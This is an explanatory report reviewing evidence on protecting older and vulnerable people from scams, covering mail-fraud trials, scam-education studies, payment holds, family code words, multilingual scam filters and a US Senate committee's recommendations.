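US postal inspectors sometimes intercept payments to mail scammers, who typically tell people they have won a prize and must pay a fee to claim it. The inspectors return the envelopes with a yellow sticker but no explanation. *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,253 of these victims. One group got a letter on how to recognise scams, another got a series of mailings that encouraged them to resist and report fraud, and a control group got only the sticker. Inspectors then watched for four months to see who responded to mail scams again.

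A series of mailings reduced repeat victimisation by five percentage points, or about one household in 20. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) reports this as a 22% reduction in risk. Together, the two figures imply that about 23% of the control group responded again, compared with 18% of those who got the mailings. Judging by the reported p-value of 0.029, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from half a point to more than nine points.

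This evidence is unusually good because the inspectors observed what people did instead of relying on victims' memories. Letters also reach people whom other campaigns miss. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention, United States, 1999-2023*, the archive entry for the project's data, notes that socially isolated older people are unlikely to pick up leaflets at libraries or senior centres, and that many older people don't use the internet. But the trial covered paper scams and known victims, and sending cryptocurrency to a fake investment platform involves no mail that inspectors could intercept.

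The FBI's Operation Level Up does something similar for online fraud. According to the US Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026), the bureau searches complaints for cryptocurrency scams still in progress and contacts the victims. It had notified more than 8,100 people by the end of 2025, and 77% of them didn't know they were being scammed. The estimated savings exceed $511 million, or about $63,000 per person. There was no control group, so this figure depends on a guess about how much more the victims would have paid. The programme probably helps people with large savings more than those with little to lose.

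### Phone games that helped women most

The automated phone games in Uganda are the best example of a measure that narrowed a gap. They work on basic phones and don't require reading. The games cut the share of women who lost money from 8.3% to 5.7%. If half of the customers were women, the overall results imply that the share of men who lost money fell only from about 5.9% to 5.7%, so nearly all the benefit went to women.

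An operator could record such games in another language without building a new AI system. The operator would still have to adapt the stories to local scams and test the games again, since a result from Uganda might not hold elsewhere.

### One message to every customer

Mass warnings are cheaper, but a Danish study of one such warning found no benefit. In September 2020 the bank Spar Nord sent a message through its online portal to customers over 40, telling them to hang up on callers who asked for login codes. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, studied 247 fraud victims and 1,200 other customers from the six months before and after the message. They checked whether fraud changed differently among older and younger customers, and whether customers just above the age limit were less likely to be defrauded than those just below it.

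Neither comparison showed a significant effect, although criminals had obtained login details by phone in 149 of the 247 cases. With so few victims, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Some customers may never have read the message, and others may have found it hard to apply when a caller claimed to be from the bank that had sent it.

Personal warnings have done better. In an American trial that Jensen and colleagues describe, volunteers phoned 895 past fraud victims and either warned them about a scam or asked about their television preferences. Two or four weeks later, those warned were less likely to fall for a mock fraud. Warnings about the same scam as the mock fraud led to more outright refusals, but their effect seemed to wear off, unlike that of warnings about a different scam.

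### Learning to recognise scams

Most education trials measure whether people can recognise a scam in a test, which is only indirect evidence about losses. Four of these trials show how much the results depend on the method and the audience.

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, 2021) gave American adults advice about investment fraud, either in a three-minute video or as text. Roy, G and Mukherjee (*ShieldUp!*, 2025) had people in India play a 15-minute mobile game that simulated scams. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (*Can you spot a scam?*, 2023) showed Kenyans common tips, such as watching for typos, unknown senders and shortened links. Deng, Chen and colleagues (*Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, 2026) had older adults in China chat with an AI scammer, try to persuade an AI victim not to pay, or read a scam conversation.

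| Study | People | Result straight afterwards | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues | 1,976 US adults | Willingness to invest in frauds was 3.0 to 3.2 out of 10, compared with 5.4 without the advice | No effect after six months, except among people who got a reminder at three months |
| Roy and colleagues | 3,000 people in India | "Moderate" improvement in spotting scams | Still improved after 21 days |
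| Kubilay and colleagues | 1,000 people in Kenya | 8 points more scams recognised, but 9 points fewer genuine messages | Not tested |
| Deng and colleagues | 144 older adults in China | Both chat groups got better at identifying signs of fraud | No significant difference between groups after a month, among the 84 who returned |

In the American study, people with low financial literacy who had only read the text were less likely, six months later, to expect a loss from the fraudulent offers. The video had no such effect. This subgroup result may be due to chance, but until someone repeats the study, video or audio looks safer than text for this group.

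The Kenyan tips made people more suspicious of genuine messages as well as scams. Among 1,000 messages like those in the test, 100 of them scams, people given the tips would catch 8 more scams but mistake 81 more genuine messages for scams. The test messages were harder than average, so the tips would probably cause fewer such mistakes in daily life. They reduced accuracy on genuine messages only when those messages had features that the tips warned about. Banks and phone companies could therefore help by leaving such features, including shortened links, out of their own texts.

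The tips seemed to improve overall accuracy only for people with education beyond secondary school and those who already used many digital financial services. Advice to look for typos will also become less useful as scammers use AI to write their messages.

The Indian game initially made players warier of genuine offers too, but this wariness had worn off after 21 days. The researchers retested only the players and a group that had watched awareness videos, so the later results have no untrained comparison group.

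In the Chinese study, people who tried to help a victim saw all three of the planned warning signs in 90% of their conversations. Those who faced the scammer themselves saw all three in only 35%, often because they lost interest or ended the chat early. Disengaging is the right response to a real scammer, but it gave them less practice. The test included no genuine messages, so it couldn't show whether participants had become too suspicious. Each session took about half an hour with a researcher present, or 72 hours for 144 people. A community centre could offer this to its members, but it would be expensive for a whole country.

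### Slowing down payments

Banks can also give victims more time to notice a scam. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. US brokerage firms must try to get the name of a trusted contact from each customer, and they may temporarily hold withdrawals if they suspect that someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over. These rules show that holds and trusted contacts are practical, but not how much money they save.

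Checking the payee's name, as M-Pesa does in Kenya, works on basic phones and delays honest customers by only a few seconds. M-Pesa reversal requests have fallen, but the drop doesn't measure how much fraud the check prevented.

Delays are harder on honest customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank delays 10,000 payments by a day because each is over $1,000 and goes to a new payee. Fifty are scams, and a fifth of the victims realise in time, so the bank stops 10 scams and delays 9,950 honest payments, nearly 1,000 for each scam stopped. If it delayed only the 500 riskiest payments and these included 30 of the scams, it would stop six and delay 470 honest payments, about 78 for each scam stopped. Even one delay can be serious for a tenant who needs to pay a deposit that day.

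A fixed limit also protects richer people better. A daily limit of $1,000 on payments to new payees would slow down a scammer who wanted $100,000 from a retired couple, but it wouldn't protect a household about to send its last $500. The bank could instead hold any payment above half of the customer's balance. That would cover both cases, but it would delay more of poor people's honest payments, because rent often takes most of their balance.

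A trusted contact can interrupt a scam that the customer still believes in. But people with no reliable friend or relative can't use this protection, and sometimes the contact is the person stealing the money.

### Help from the family

Many older people already rely on relatives to check suspicious calls. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States.

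One participant followed a grandson's advice to let unknown callers leave a message, but people who ignored such calls had missed important information, including urgent medical notifications. Others planned to check by ringing the relative themselves, which works only if the relative answers. Many had agreed on a family code word. One grandmother asked a caller which of her three grandsons he was, and he hung up.

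A study like this can reveal what people do and what goes wrong, including problems a survey might miss, but not how common these habits are or whether they reduce losses. The participants all lived in one facility, and many had relatives to call. The study also can't show whether the grandmother's question would have worked against a scammer who had researched her family online.

A code word costs nothing, works in any language and on any phone, and, unlike listening for a fake voice, doesn't become less reliable as voice cloning improves. But people have to remember to ask for it when they are frightened, and it doesn't help against a scammer who poses as a new friend or partner. Think Global Health quotes a romance-scam victim who said, "My children won't even call me once a month," and who valued the daily messages despite knowing that the affection wasn't real.

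### Protection in more languages

To build scam filters and warnings for another language, developers need local examples. Kubilay and colleagues found 116 relevant posts with screenshots on Twitter and asked members of Kenya's largest fraud-detection Facebook group for more. The group supplied 922 examples, about 62% of them scams. Two research assistants independently classified 516 messages, and a third resolved disagreements. The team used the messages to test people, but developers could collect messages the same way to train or test a filter. They would need genuine messages as much as scams, so that the filter learns not to block messages from a real bank.

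Finding enough examples and keeping them up to date may be harder than labelling them. If a native speaker can label 60 messages an hour, having two people label each of 5,000 messages would take about 167 hours in total, or roughly a month of full-time work for one person. A Facebook group will miss people who are offline or can't write, but a phone company could let them report scams by voice message in their own language.

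If a Hausa speaker reports the phone number or mobile money account that a scammer used, an operator can block it for customers who speak any language, because these details need no translation. Sharing such reports between companies would protect more people but also spread mistakes, so a trader whose account was wrongly blocked would need a quick way to appeal.

Native speakers should also test the finished system on slang, mixed languages and voice messages. Small tests can mislead because chance alone can create large apparent gaps between languages. At 800 cases per language, the larger sample size in Sabadin and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 languages would take 16,000 cases. A filter that passed would still need a trial to show whether it reduced losses.

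### What the Senate committee's report recommends

The Senate Special Committee on Aging published its report in 2026. Staff from both parties wrote it, but the committee did not formally adopt its recommendations. Most of those on fraud ask Congress to pass bills that senators have already introduced:

| Recommendation | What it would do | Evidence that it reduces losses |
|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act | Ban AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness without consent, and make platforms that knowingly host them liable | No trial cited |
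| National Strategy for Combating Scams Act | Require the FBI to lead a national strategy | No trial cited |
| GUARD Act | Let police use federal grants for training on elder fraud and tools to trace cryptocurrency | Estimated savings from Operation Level Up, without a control group |
| ReportScams.gov Act | Create one federal website for reporting scams, with tracking numbers | No trial cited; an easier FTC website did increase complaints |
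| Less stigma and more use of existing education | Encourage older people to report fraud and show them how | Mixed results from education trials |
| Tax Relief for Victims of Crimes, Scams, and Disasters Act | Let victims deduct their losses from their taxes | Eases losses rather than preventing them |

Education is the only recommendation whose general approach is supported by randomised trials. Repeated, personal or interactive programmes worked better in those trials, but the report doesn't limit its recommendation to them. A national strategy is hard to test in a trial, but it could still be worthwhile because at least 13 federal agencies have a role in fighting scams and they coordinate little with each other.

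The NO FAKES Act could put pressure on platforms and voice-cloning companies, but it would do little to stop a scammer abroad who runs a downloaded model on his own computer and phones victims directly.

The tax deduction wouldn't help the poorest victims. A person who loses $10,000 and can deduct it all at a 24% tax rate saves $2,400, while a person too poor to owe income tax saves nothing. The deduction could still matter a great deal to a retired person who owes tax on savings that a scammer has taken.

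The report also recommends a national study of how AI affects older people. None of its recommendations covers payment delays or scam warnings in more languages.

### Can protection become surveillance or exclusion?

To protect a particular group, a bank or government usually has to know who belongs to it. A bank that treats every customer over 70 as vulnerable will question many competent people about ordinary payments. A list of lonely or confused customers would be valuable to scammers if it leaked. And if reimbursement rules make a bank cover scam losses, restricting or closing the accounts of customers it considers risky may be cheaper than protecting them.

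Even the mail-fraud trial depended on surveillance, since postal inspectors monitored whether victims sent money again. But the researchers chose households by the return addresses on unopened envelopes already on their way to suspected scammers, so they did not need to study everyone's mail or guess who was vulnerable. Banks can likewise respond to a suspicious payee rather than to the customer's age, income or language.

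*Detecting Elder Fraud Without Surveilling Elders* favours detection that people choose to turn on. People who would never turn it on need automatic protection, and how acceptable that is depends on how much personal information it reveals. Showing a payee's name, for example, tells the sender who owns a phone number, while analysing every call exposes far more.

Leaving people unprotected can also exclude them, as when women avoid mobile money because they fear fraud. A regulator could watch for both exclusion and weak protection by requiring banks to publish, for each age group and language, how often they delay payments, refuse them or close accounts, alongside the losses they prevent. Banks would have to collect some of the personal data that critics worry about, but the regulator would need only totals.
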